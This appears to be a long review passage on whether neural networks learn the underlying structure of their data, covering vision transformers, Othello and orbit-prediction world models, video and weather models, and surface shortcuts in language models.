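In a vision transformer, one patch's representation can affect another's only through attention, so Doshi and colleagues could test which connections the score depends on. They used a version of DINOv2 that scores 61.1% and divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide.

They altered one layer at a time. In the near-only condition, each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps of it on the grid. In the far-only condition, it could draw only on patches beyond that distance. The extra token that supplies the answer could still draw on every patch.

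Doshi and colleagues found that near-only attention lowered the score sharply when imposed in the middle layers, and less in the early or late layers. Far-only attention made little or no difference in any layer. The answer token still had access to the whole image, so near-only attention must have lowered the score by stopping distant patches from exchanging information directly. Near-only attention disrupted the supervised ViT-B/16 less. The researchers also tested four sizes of DINOv2 by removing the distant connections from every layer before or after a chosen point, and the middle layers again mattered most. These experiments are evidence of what the network uses, as well as what it encodes.

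However, near-only attention removes about 95% of the connections of a patch in the middle of the grid, while far-only attention removes about 5%, because only 13 of the 256 patches, counting the patch itself, are within two steps. Some of the difference in damage could therefore come from the number of connections removed rather than their length. The supervised transformer lost a similar proportion and was less affected, which counts against that explanation, although its score could not have fallen as far. Removing an equal number of connections at random would be a better control. "Far" also begins at three patches, or 42 pixels, which is less than the width of one anagram piece. The experiment is good evidence that DINOv2 relies on connections beyond the immediate neighbourhood, but those connections need not span the whole animal.

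Doshi and colleagues also measured how similarly each layer of a network represented different pictures, to trace the change from pieces to animals. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring network trained with captions, pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar representations. Just past the middle of the network, representations of the same animal made from different pieces began to resemble each other more than representations of different animals did. By the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference to the similarity. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces still had the most similar representations in the last layer.

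In a follow-up, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) separated each patch's position from its content. In high-scoring networks, position information stayed intact into the deeper layers, while context changed how the content was represented. A network needs both to represent, for example, that an ear is above an eye.

### Objective, architecture or data

Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to training objectives that link parts with wholes. DINOv2 trains one network on small crops of an image to match the output of another network that sees a larger view, so the representation of a part must predict the representation of the whole. Models trained on captions similarly learn from descriptions of the entire image. Masked autoencoders did not show the same change from pieces to animals in their middle layers.

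Architecture also matters. The standard ViT-B/16 encodes each patch's absolute position in the image. Supervised versions that encode the patches' positions relative to one another, instead of or in addition to their absolute positions, scored between 38.9% and 52.8%, compared with 23.6% for the standard one. Models trained on labels can therefore represent arrangement fairly well.

The amount of training data is a rival explanation, because SigLIP and DINOv2 learned from many more images than the supervised transformers did. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) found that data mattered most in a related test. They used eleven quadrilaterals, from a square to irregular figures, that differ only in their sides and angles. They measured how different each pair looked to people by how quickly and accurately people spotted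 the odd one out, then compared these differences with the distances between each network's representations of the same shapes.

The best networks correlated with people at about 0.9, close to the limit of 0.99 set by the consistency of the human data. A symbolic model, which lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides, reached 0.68. Networks trained only on the standard ImageNet dataset all did worse than the symbolic model, and those trained on two billion images all did better. The training method and the number of parameters had no measurable effect. Pajot and colleagues used whichever layer of each network matched people best, an advantage the symbolic model did not have. The networks still fell short of people at relating photographs to schematic drawings, such as a fish made from an ellipse and a triangle.

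These results do not refute the explanation based on objectives, because telling a square from a trapezium is a different task from recognising an anagram. But they make it risky to attribute a difference between networks to their objectives when the amount of training data also differs. Separating the two effects would require training networks of the same design on the same images with different losses.

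### How categories nest

The standard loss for ImageNet treats its 1,000 labels as unrelated. If a network gives the correct label, "beagle", a probability of 60%, the loss is the same whether the other 40% goes to "basset" or to "school bus". The loss therefore doesn't directly reward placing beagles nearer to bassets than to buses. The linear network that learned to separate animals from plants before it learned to separate sparrows from trout was trained on a different kind of target, which included properties that all the animals shared.

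Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested how well networks represent such relations and then trained them to represent them better. They started from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a person saw three pictures and picked the odd one out, leaving the two they judged most similar.

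A network can do the same task without learning to give answers. The similarity S of two pictures is the dot product of the vectors that represent them, and for pictures i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the closest pair is

P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

Suppose the similarity is 2 for a lizard and a fern, 1 for the lizard and a dog, and 0 for the dog and the fern. The three pairs then have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network picks the dog as the odd one out. Real networks make this kind of mistake. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained on ImageNet placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

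People's judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers first used them to adjust a single "teacher" network, a large version of SigLIP. They left the network unchanged and learned a linear map, plus a constant shift, to make its probabilities match people's, including how divided people were. A penalty kept the map from disturbing similarities between closely related things. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, where disagreement among people set a ceiling of 66.7%. Since a linear map was enough, SigLIP must already have encoded much of the structure, even though other features influenced its similarities more.

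Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the teacher to create training data for other networks. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representation and drew ten million sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another. They fine-tuned the other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for these sets, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

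To test the result at several levels, they collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of image set. The scores below give how often a network picked the same odd one out as most people did, where guessing would give 33%:

| Images in the set | Before alignment | After alignment | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
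| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

On sets of images from three different categories, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet had the lowest score of any model, barely above guessing. Classifiers of this kind were very good at sets with two images from one category. They had learned from labels to separate categories, but had learned much less about which categories belong together. After alignment, some networks matched the majority's choice more often than individual people did, which is possible because a majority vote cancels out individual quirks.

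Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer versions. They roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks before alignment, but did substantially worse than the aligned networks.

### Whether matching people makes a network right

People can misjudge how things are related, for example by grouping a dolphin with a shark instead of a horse, its closer relative. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement contains flaws and contradictions and may vary between individuals and cultures, and that perfect agreement with it may be undesirable. A model aligned with human judgement could therefore learn people's mistakes along with their knowledge.

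Alignment also improved accuracy on tests that do not score similarity judgements. In the four BREEDS benchmarks, the training and test images show different members of the same broad category, so a network might learn "dog" from spaniels and then have to recognise terriers. Alignment raised accuracy on all four for every type of network tested. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points.

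Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained classifiers on the networks' representations with one labelled example per class. Alignment helped in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. The ImageNet transformer improved even on aerial photographs of land use, where one might expect texture to matter more than people's ideas about objects.

Some of these gains may come from the teacher's training on a very large collection of captioned images rather than from the human judgements. A comparison between an aligned model and a control model without the human alignment partly addresses this. Where the two models differed on similarity, every participant agreed more often with the aligned one. But that comparison measures agreement with people, so it does not show how much of the improvement under distribution shift came from the human judgements.

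BREEDS is also a favourable test for this method because it rewards grouping spaniels with terriers, as people's judgements encourage. The correct answers in ImageNet-A are also names that people give to things. Human judgements therefore seem to be a useful guide to which features will stay predictive in object recognition. There is less reason to expect this for the pneumonia scans, where the correct answer depends on the patient's lungs and scans that look alike to most people may need different diagnoses.

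## Whether sequence models recover the system behind the data

Researchers know the rules that produce the moves in a board game or the positions of an orbiting planet, so they do not need human judgements as a guide to the right level of description. They can train a sequence model, which learns to predict the next item in a series, on moves or positions alone. They can then check whether it has acquired a world model, an internal representation of the system's state and rules.

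### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves gives the squares played but not the discs' current colours, so a reader has to replay the game to know which moves are legal.

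Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on the move lists of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the model had no information about where the squares were. After training, its first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this result, because a model trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

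They then trained probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the model's activity. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes did poorly because the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" before Black's move and "yours" before White's, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its reading on every other move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe works even on a model with a single layer.

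The model also uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues changed the recorded owner of one disc by adding a vector to the model's activations. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.1 with it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

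The model computes the board in a less tidy way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If a player has just moved to square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model towards recording B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. To find more such rules, Singh and colleagues fitted a short decision tree to each neuron, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

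Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that respond to one particular pattern of discs. Outside the centre of the board, the model's probability for the move made legal by that pattern fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in 0.8% of cases. The neurons therefore do what their trees describe, but the model can usually reach the same answer in other ways. Nanda and colleagues had already found that late in a game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

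The Othello model falls between the two networks imagined for the coin game. It tracks the right macro-variables, as a network that counted heads would, but calculates them at least partly from many special cases.

### The inductive bias probe

Probes and edits show what a model encodes and uses for the task it was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked instead what a model relies on when it has to learn something new from a few examples. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can apply them to an unfamiliar problem. Likewise, a model that has learned the state of a system should generalise according to that state.

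The inductive bias probe tests a model on a small invented task. For Othello, researchers assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each board. They fine-tune the model on 100 move lists, each labeled according to the board it leads to, then record the model's answers for other move lists. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting each time from the original model. Because the labels are random, no single answer is correct for a board missing from the examples. But a model that relies on the board should always give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for lists that lead to different boards.

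Two scores measure this. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and let m_D(x) be the model's answer after fine-tuning on the invented dataset D. Then

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

where the probabilities are over pairs of inputs and over datasets. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is high if the model treats inputs with the same state alike. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is high if it treats inputs with different states differently. A model that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB, so both are necessary. Since two different boards have the same random label half the time, even an ideal model would often give them the same answer. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

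The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so they are the same whether a model records discs as black and white or as mine and yours. However, someone has to propose the states before running the test.

Vafa and colleagues first tested models on a simple world in which a walker moves left or right along a line of five positions. Every model they trained always chose legal moves. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 for R-IB and 0.92 for D-IB, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. In Othello, the transformer's first choice was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. Vafa and colleagues concluded that models can predict sequences very well without a strong bias towards the system that produced them.

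The Othello scores are hard to interpret because a transformer without pretraining did at least as well as the pretrained one on both measures, scoring 0.71 and 0.84. Yet pretraining clearly helped on questions about the board. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was 95.6% accurate, and the one without pretraining was 75.4% accurate.

Vafa and colleagues also report that the scores are correlated with accuracy on three such questions, but they omit the signs, which their published tables imply are negative. Across the ten trained and untrained networks, their combined score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), has a correlation of about −0.96 with accuracy at judging which colour holds more edge squares. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this correlation, but leaving it out does not make the correlation positive. These results therefore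 do not support using the Othello scores to predict how well a model will transfer what it has learned.

### Boards with the same legal moves

In Othello, many different boards have exactly the same legal next moves. Training rewards the model only for predicting the next move, so at any one step it doesn't directly reward telling those boards apart. Vafa and colleagues call the grouping of boards by their legal moves the next-token coarsening.

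To see whether models use this grouping, they split D-IB into two parts. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. All five types of network they trained showed a gap in the same direction, and it also appeared in the world with a walker on a line. In another test, they fine-tuned a model to draw the whole board. Even when it drew some discs in the wrong colour, its board often had the same legal moves as the real one.

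Grouping boards by their legal moves is a coarse-graining fitted to the loss rather than to the game. Two boards with the same legal moves may have different legal moves after the next turn, because the same move may flip different discs on each. Knowing the current group is therefore not enough to predict the next one, so the groups fail the condition that makes the number of heads a good summary in the original coin game.

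The effect explains only part of the low scores. The transformer's D-IB was 0.624 over all pairs of different boards and 0.625 over pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must be too rare to lower the overall score much. Most of the boards that the fine-tuned model confused also differed in their legal moves. The result is compatible with the earlier probes, because a model can encode nearly every disc and still rely mostly on legal moves when it learns a new task.

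### An orbit model without a law of gravity

Astronomy offers a famous case of two good descriptions at different depths. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where it will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling apples and tides:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained to predict planetary orbits, as Kepler's laws do, would also learn Newton's law of gravitation.

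They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and star at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position with an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. At 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had stopped moving.

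In Newton's description, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 small invented tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly.

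In a larger test, they fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions for five samples of other systems. The search found a different false law for each sample, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five laws did not contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that looked up the most similar known states.

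The five formulas describe one fine-tuned network, so they are probably five poor approximations of one irregular function rather than separate laws. Another difficulty is that positions alone cannot determine the force, because a planet's path around a much heavier star depends very little on the planet's mass, while the force is proportional to it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training examples. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do determine both masses, and again obtained a false law.

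### Why one model fits ellipses and another computes forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to choices in the model's design. The first was splitting the coordinates into 7,000 bins. Each bin is represented by a vector that starts out random, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones, and the model has to learn from the data which bins are close together. They found that in the model released by Vafa and colleagues, the best linear prediction of a bin's position from its vector had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a model cannot work out distances, let alone one over the distance squared.

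They studied the problem further with simple waves in one dimension. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the predictions coarser.

The alternative is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that when a model feeds its own predictions back in, small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training so that the model learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they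 tried.

Even this model did not primarily learn forces. The deciding factor was its context length, the number of earlier positions it could use. If r(t) is the planet's position relative to the star and Δt is the time between observations, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) = −GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ is the acceleration due to a star of mass M. The first two terms continue the planet's last step in a straight line. The third is the pull of the star. A model that sees only two positions can get the straight line by simple arithmetic, so the main thing left for it to work out is the pull.

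A model that sees 100 positions has another option. The size, shape and direction of an ellipse stay the same throughout the orbit, so the model can estimate them from all the positions and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues looked for both kinds of quantity with linear probes and obtained these approximate R² values:

| Positions in the context | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
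| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results. (The caption of one appendix figure states the relationship the wrong way round.)

The longer context also gave more accurate predictions. Extrapolating from only two positions magnifies their errors. If each is off by a random amount of typical size σ, the straight-line continuation is off by about 2.2σ. Fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out some of the error. On this data, Kepler's description therefore gave a lower loss, and the model learned Newton's only when the researchers removed the additional positions needed to fit an ellipse.

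Both descriptions work for a single planet circling a star, but they differ when conditions change. If a collision knocked the planet off course, two positions recorded afterwards would be enough for Newton's method, but an ellipse fitted to the whole record would mix the old orbit with the new one. Kepler's ellipses also fail when several bodies pull strongly on one another. For such reasons, Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model will generalise better.

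An R² of 0.9 means each model also encoded much of the other description, and the probes do not establish which quantities the models used. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so we do not know whether their two-position model would apply Newton's law to a new task. They chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation requires two. A scientist studying an unknown system would not know which context length leads to the deeper law.

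### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

Another reply is that the test was at fault. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, replicated the orbit model and trained a linear probe on its activity without changing the model. In 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the model had done much of the computation needed to estimate the force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.05. Fine-tuning had made the planet's speed and distance harder to read from the neurons it changed most, but had barely affected how well mass could be read.

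Internò and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data were too narrow, because every example had a star of exactly one solar mass. That explanation applies to the test on our own solar system, but not to the false laws in the larger test, for which Vafa and colleagues used stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted badly, and the linear probe could barely recover the gas's internal energy, with an average error of about 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned the task during fine-tuning.

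The two groups measure different things. The probe is evidence that the orbit model encodes something close to the force, but the fine-tuning result is evidence that the model does not readily build on it when learning from new examples. Someone who hopes to extract a law from a trained model may need only the encoding, while an engineer who plans to fine-tune the model for a new job also needs the model to build on what it encodes.

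In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues tested whether some knowledge of physics could improve a similar orbit model that still predicted coordinates in bins. In one version, the model also had to estimate each planet's angular momentum during training, which stays constant along an orbit. In the original comparison, its average squared error when continuing an orbit unaided fell from 1.08 to 0.14. It is less clear that the gain came from learning a conserved quantity, because in a later comparison, a version trained to estimate a quantity that is not conserved did better in two of five training runs.

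Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 when the two point the same way. The average cosine rose from 0.34 for the plain model to 0.54 for one that used positions relative to the star and learned how its representation of each planet should change over time. This was the best of nine versions, but it is still far from 1 and comes from a single pretraining run. Improving the forecasts did not always improve the physics. Adding a component that compared pairs of bodies cut the relative-position model's forecasting error by more than two-thirds but made its angular momentum drift more.

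### Quantities that never vary in training

Training does little to teach a model how a quantity matters if that quantity is the same in every example. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) demonstrates this with charged particles in an external field. During training, every particle had a positive charge and circled in the same direction. The models were then tested with a negative charge, which should reverse the motion. One unstructured model got the direction right in only two of ten training runs, and another in only one of ten. They had learned the direction as fixed. A model whose design treated the charge as a separate factor reversed the direction in all ten runs.

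Gravity poses the same problem for models that learn from ordinary videos, since nearly everything in them falls at the same rate. *NewtPhys* (2026) trained small networks to estimate gravity from the internal activity of vision models. When gravity was stronger or weaker than Earth's, the networks estimated its direction about as well as before, but its strength much less accurately. *PhysEditWorld* (2026) asked a video generator for scenes with three different strengths of gravity. At first, the motion in the scenes did not follow the requested order of strengths. After the generator was fine-tuned on examples with varied gravity, the motion followed the correct order for all three. This result comes from one group of matched scenes, but it suggests that the generator failed at first because gravity varied too little in its training data.

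### Physical laws in video generators

Researchers have not agreed on which internal state to look for in video generators, so most tests compare the generators' output with known physical laws. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave generators footage from 130 real experiments and checked whether the continuations obeyed conservation laws, such as conservation of energy. The models tested often produced attractive videos that broke these laws. *PhysWeep* (2026) cites an earlier finding that video models do well under conditions like those in training, but outside those conditions behave as if they are copying individual cases.

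Newer models do better on some laws. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (November 2026) tested six video models whose training loss contained no physics. Given two seconds of earlier video, five reproduced all three tiers of the laws tested, including a softening effect barely visible in the training data. Two models trained from scratch also learned this effect and fitted the data more closely. Predicting pixels can therefore be enough to learn a regularity beyond the general look of the motion.

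In *Apple-π* (2026), video models generally scored lower on scenes with several laws than on scenes with just one. For example, when a ball rolls off a table and hits another ball, its speed at the edge determines how it falls, and its speed at the end of the fall determines the collision. A model that has learned how falls and collisions typically look can get each part roughly right without using the speed from the fall to predict the collision. The models also did worse on real footage than on simulated scenes governed by the same laws.

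### Coarse data and accurate weather forecasts

Weather models are a practical test of the same question. Physicists know the equations that govern air, but no dataset contains every gust, so networks learn from records of the atmosphere at widely spaced points and times. These records leave out the small, fast motions through which tiny disturbances can grow until they change the weather everywhere (the butterfly effect).

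*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) found that networks trained on such records learn a system in which errors in large-scale weather patterns grow much more slowly than in the real atmosphere. The networks account for the average influence of the small motions without representing them. With more complete training data, they behaved more like the real atmosphere but made less accurate practical forecasts. As with the orbits, the description that predicted best was not the one closest to the underlying physics. A forecaster may reasonably prefer the coarse model, but a scientist studying how disturbances grow would get the wrong answer from it.

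A model can also match a summary quantity without reproducing the process that maintains it. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent weather models. Some of the models trained purely on data had realistic total energy but did not transfer it realistically between large and small scales.

*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested whether weather models have learned how atmospheric variables constrain one another. It corrected one variable, such as temperature or wind, partway through a 60-day forecast. A model that has learned these connections should then also improve its estimates of the other variables. Two of the four models did so sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that such corrections would mostly fail. The four models differed widely, so success in one is weak evidence about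 weather models in general.

Researchers have found some features inside GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, that look physical and others that do not. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) identified features that follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic ice, which is neither an input nor an output of the model. However, ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, so a feature that tracked only the time of year could look much the same. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents GraphCast's activity with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature followed the grid on which GraphCast does its calculations and had no recognisable meteorological meaning, yet removing it made forecasts of the pressure pattern worse. A network can therefore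 depend on features that reflect its own design and correspond to nothing in the atmosphere.

Learning the wrong system could matter most for rare events. According to the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), AI weather models now rival physics-based ones at forecasts up to about a month ahead, but can do worse on record-breaking extremes without precedent in their training data.

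## Surface form and abstract structure in language models

Text also has finer and coarser descriptions. The finer ones cover surface features, such as which words appear and in what order, how long the sentence is, and whether the phrasing is familiar. The coarser ones cover grammar, meaning and the rule that a problem tests. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" differ in wording but report the same event. "The judge thanked the lawyer" uses the same words as the first sentence but reports a different event.

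A language model has to keep track of surface form, because predicting the next word means choosing between "big" and "large", or between English and French. But if it also uses meaning, its answer to a question should stay the same when only the wording changes, and should change when the meaning does.

### Word overlap and grammar

One early test used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). A model can often get the right answer by predicting "yes" whenever the two share most of their words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so overlap alone could not determine the answer. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains every word of "The judge thanked the lawyer" but does not imply it. Naik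 and colleagues had earlier changed the overlap without changing the answer by adding "and true is true" to hypotheses.

Models such as BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on shortcuts such as word overlap even though they encoded the relevant grammar. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how this preference for shortcuts over grammar changes with the amount of pretraining. They fine-tuned versions of a similar model, RoBERTa, to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, the main verb ended in "-ing" in every sentence of one class and in no sentence of the other. The word "the" also came before "a" in the first class and after it in the second. A model could learn either rule and make no mistakes in training, but the two rules gave opposite answers on the test sentences.

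Warstadt and colleagues paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks like this. They scored each model by the correlation between its answers and those of the linguistic rule. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always followed the surface rule. A model that followed the linguistic rule for 80% of the sentences in each of two equal classes would score 0.6. Since both rules fit the training data, the score measures the model's inductive bias.

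Most of the models could learn each feature when it was the only one that fitted the labels, so they encoded both kinds. Models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words, however, had trouble with two of the four linguistic features. But when both kinds of feature fitted the labels, models pretrained on one million to one billion words mostly used the surface rule. Only the public version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, often used the linguistic one, and it still used the surface rule much of the time.

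Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few training sentences with ones for which only the linguistic rule gave the right label. The more text a model had seen in pretraining, the fewer of these sentences it needed:

| Words of pretraining | Share of clarifying sentences at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
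| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already part of the way there at 0% |

A share of 0.1% is only ten sentences in ten thousand. Whether the models preferred grammar also depended on the surface feature it was paired with. They seldom relied on sentence length but strongly preferred capital letters to grammar. The amount of text may not explain the whole difference between the last two rows, because the public RoBERTa also learned from a wider range of sources. Still, the models needed far less text to learn to encode grammar than to prefer it over surface features.

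### Rewording easy problems

Current models learn from far more text than BERT and RoBERTa did. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture or editing a string of letters. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture's layout but keep the logic and difficulty the same. People answered 90.8% of the originals correctly, usually in about a minute.

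Each model answered every question six times. On single tries, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. A stricter score is the chance of getting only correct answers when drawing four of the six answers to each question in a family:

family score = [C(c₁, 4) × C(c₂, 4) × C(c₃, 4) × C(c₄, 4)] / C(6, 4)⁴

Here c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct answers to the four questions, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers, its accuracy is 96%, but its family score is only one third (5/15). The five best models' average scores over all families ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with a mean of 85.8%.

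Part of this drop occurs simply because one mistake in sixteen answers is enough to fail. But among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on just one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A model that lacked the skill a family needs should fail most of its questions. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. They made 78 mistakes on it in 108 attempts, compared with 11 on the other three questions together. Changes that don't affect the logic of a question can therefore make it much harder for models.

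Most of these changes caused problems with vision rather than language. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 98.3% on arithmetic, sorting and similar tasks. This is strong evidence that rewording now has little effect on the best models for short problems of this kind, especially since Kelly and colleagues kept only variants that at least one of seven earlier models had failed.

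Familiar phrasing still causes some mistakes. In 8% of the wrong answers, or less than 1% of all answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. The 8% figure is approximate because a language model sorted the mistakes into types.

Some of a model's resistance to rewording depends on reasoning before answering. Gemini 4 Carbon had a family score of 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort. On vision tasks, it scored 69.9% at high effort and 66.8% at low effort. A model may therefore reach the abstract structure of a text problem by working through it, even when its quicker answers depend on the wording.

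Wording can also distort comparisons of models' scores across languages. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four large open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in English and Spanish. Allowing for paraphrases of the answer options narrowed the gap between the English and Spanish scores, so part of the original gap came from phrasing.

### Right answers from unintended rules

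A model can consistently give the right answer while using a different rule from the one the test's designers intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

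Beger and colleagues gave the grids to three models from 2025 as tables of digits, with one digit for each colour, and asked for both the new grid and the rule. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed listing the values that appear least often and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it depended on which digit stood for which colour, so renumbering the colours could break it without changing the pattern.

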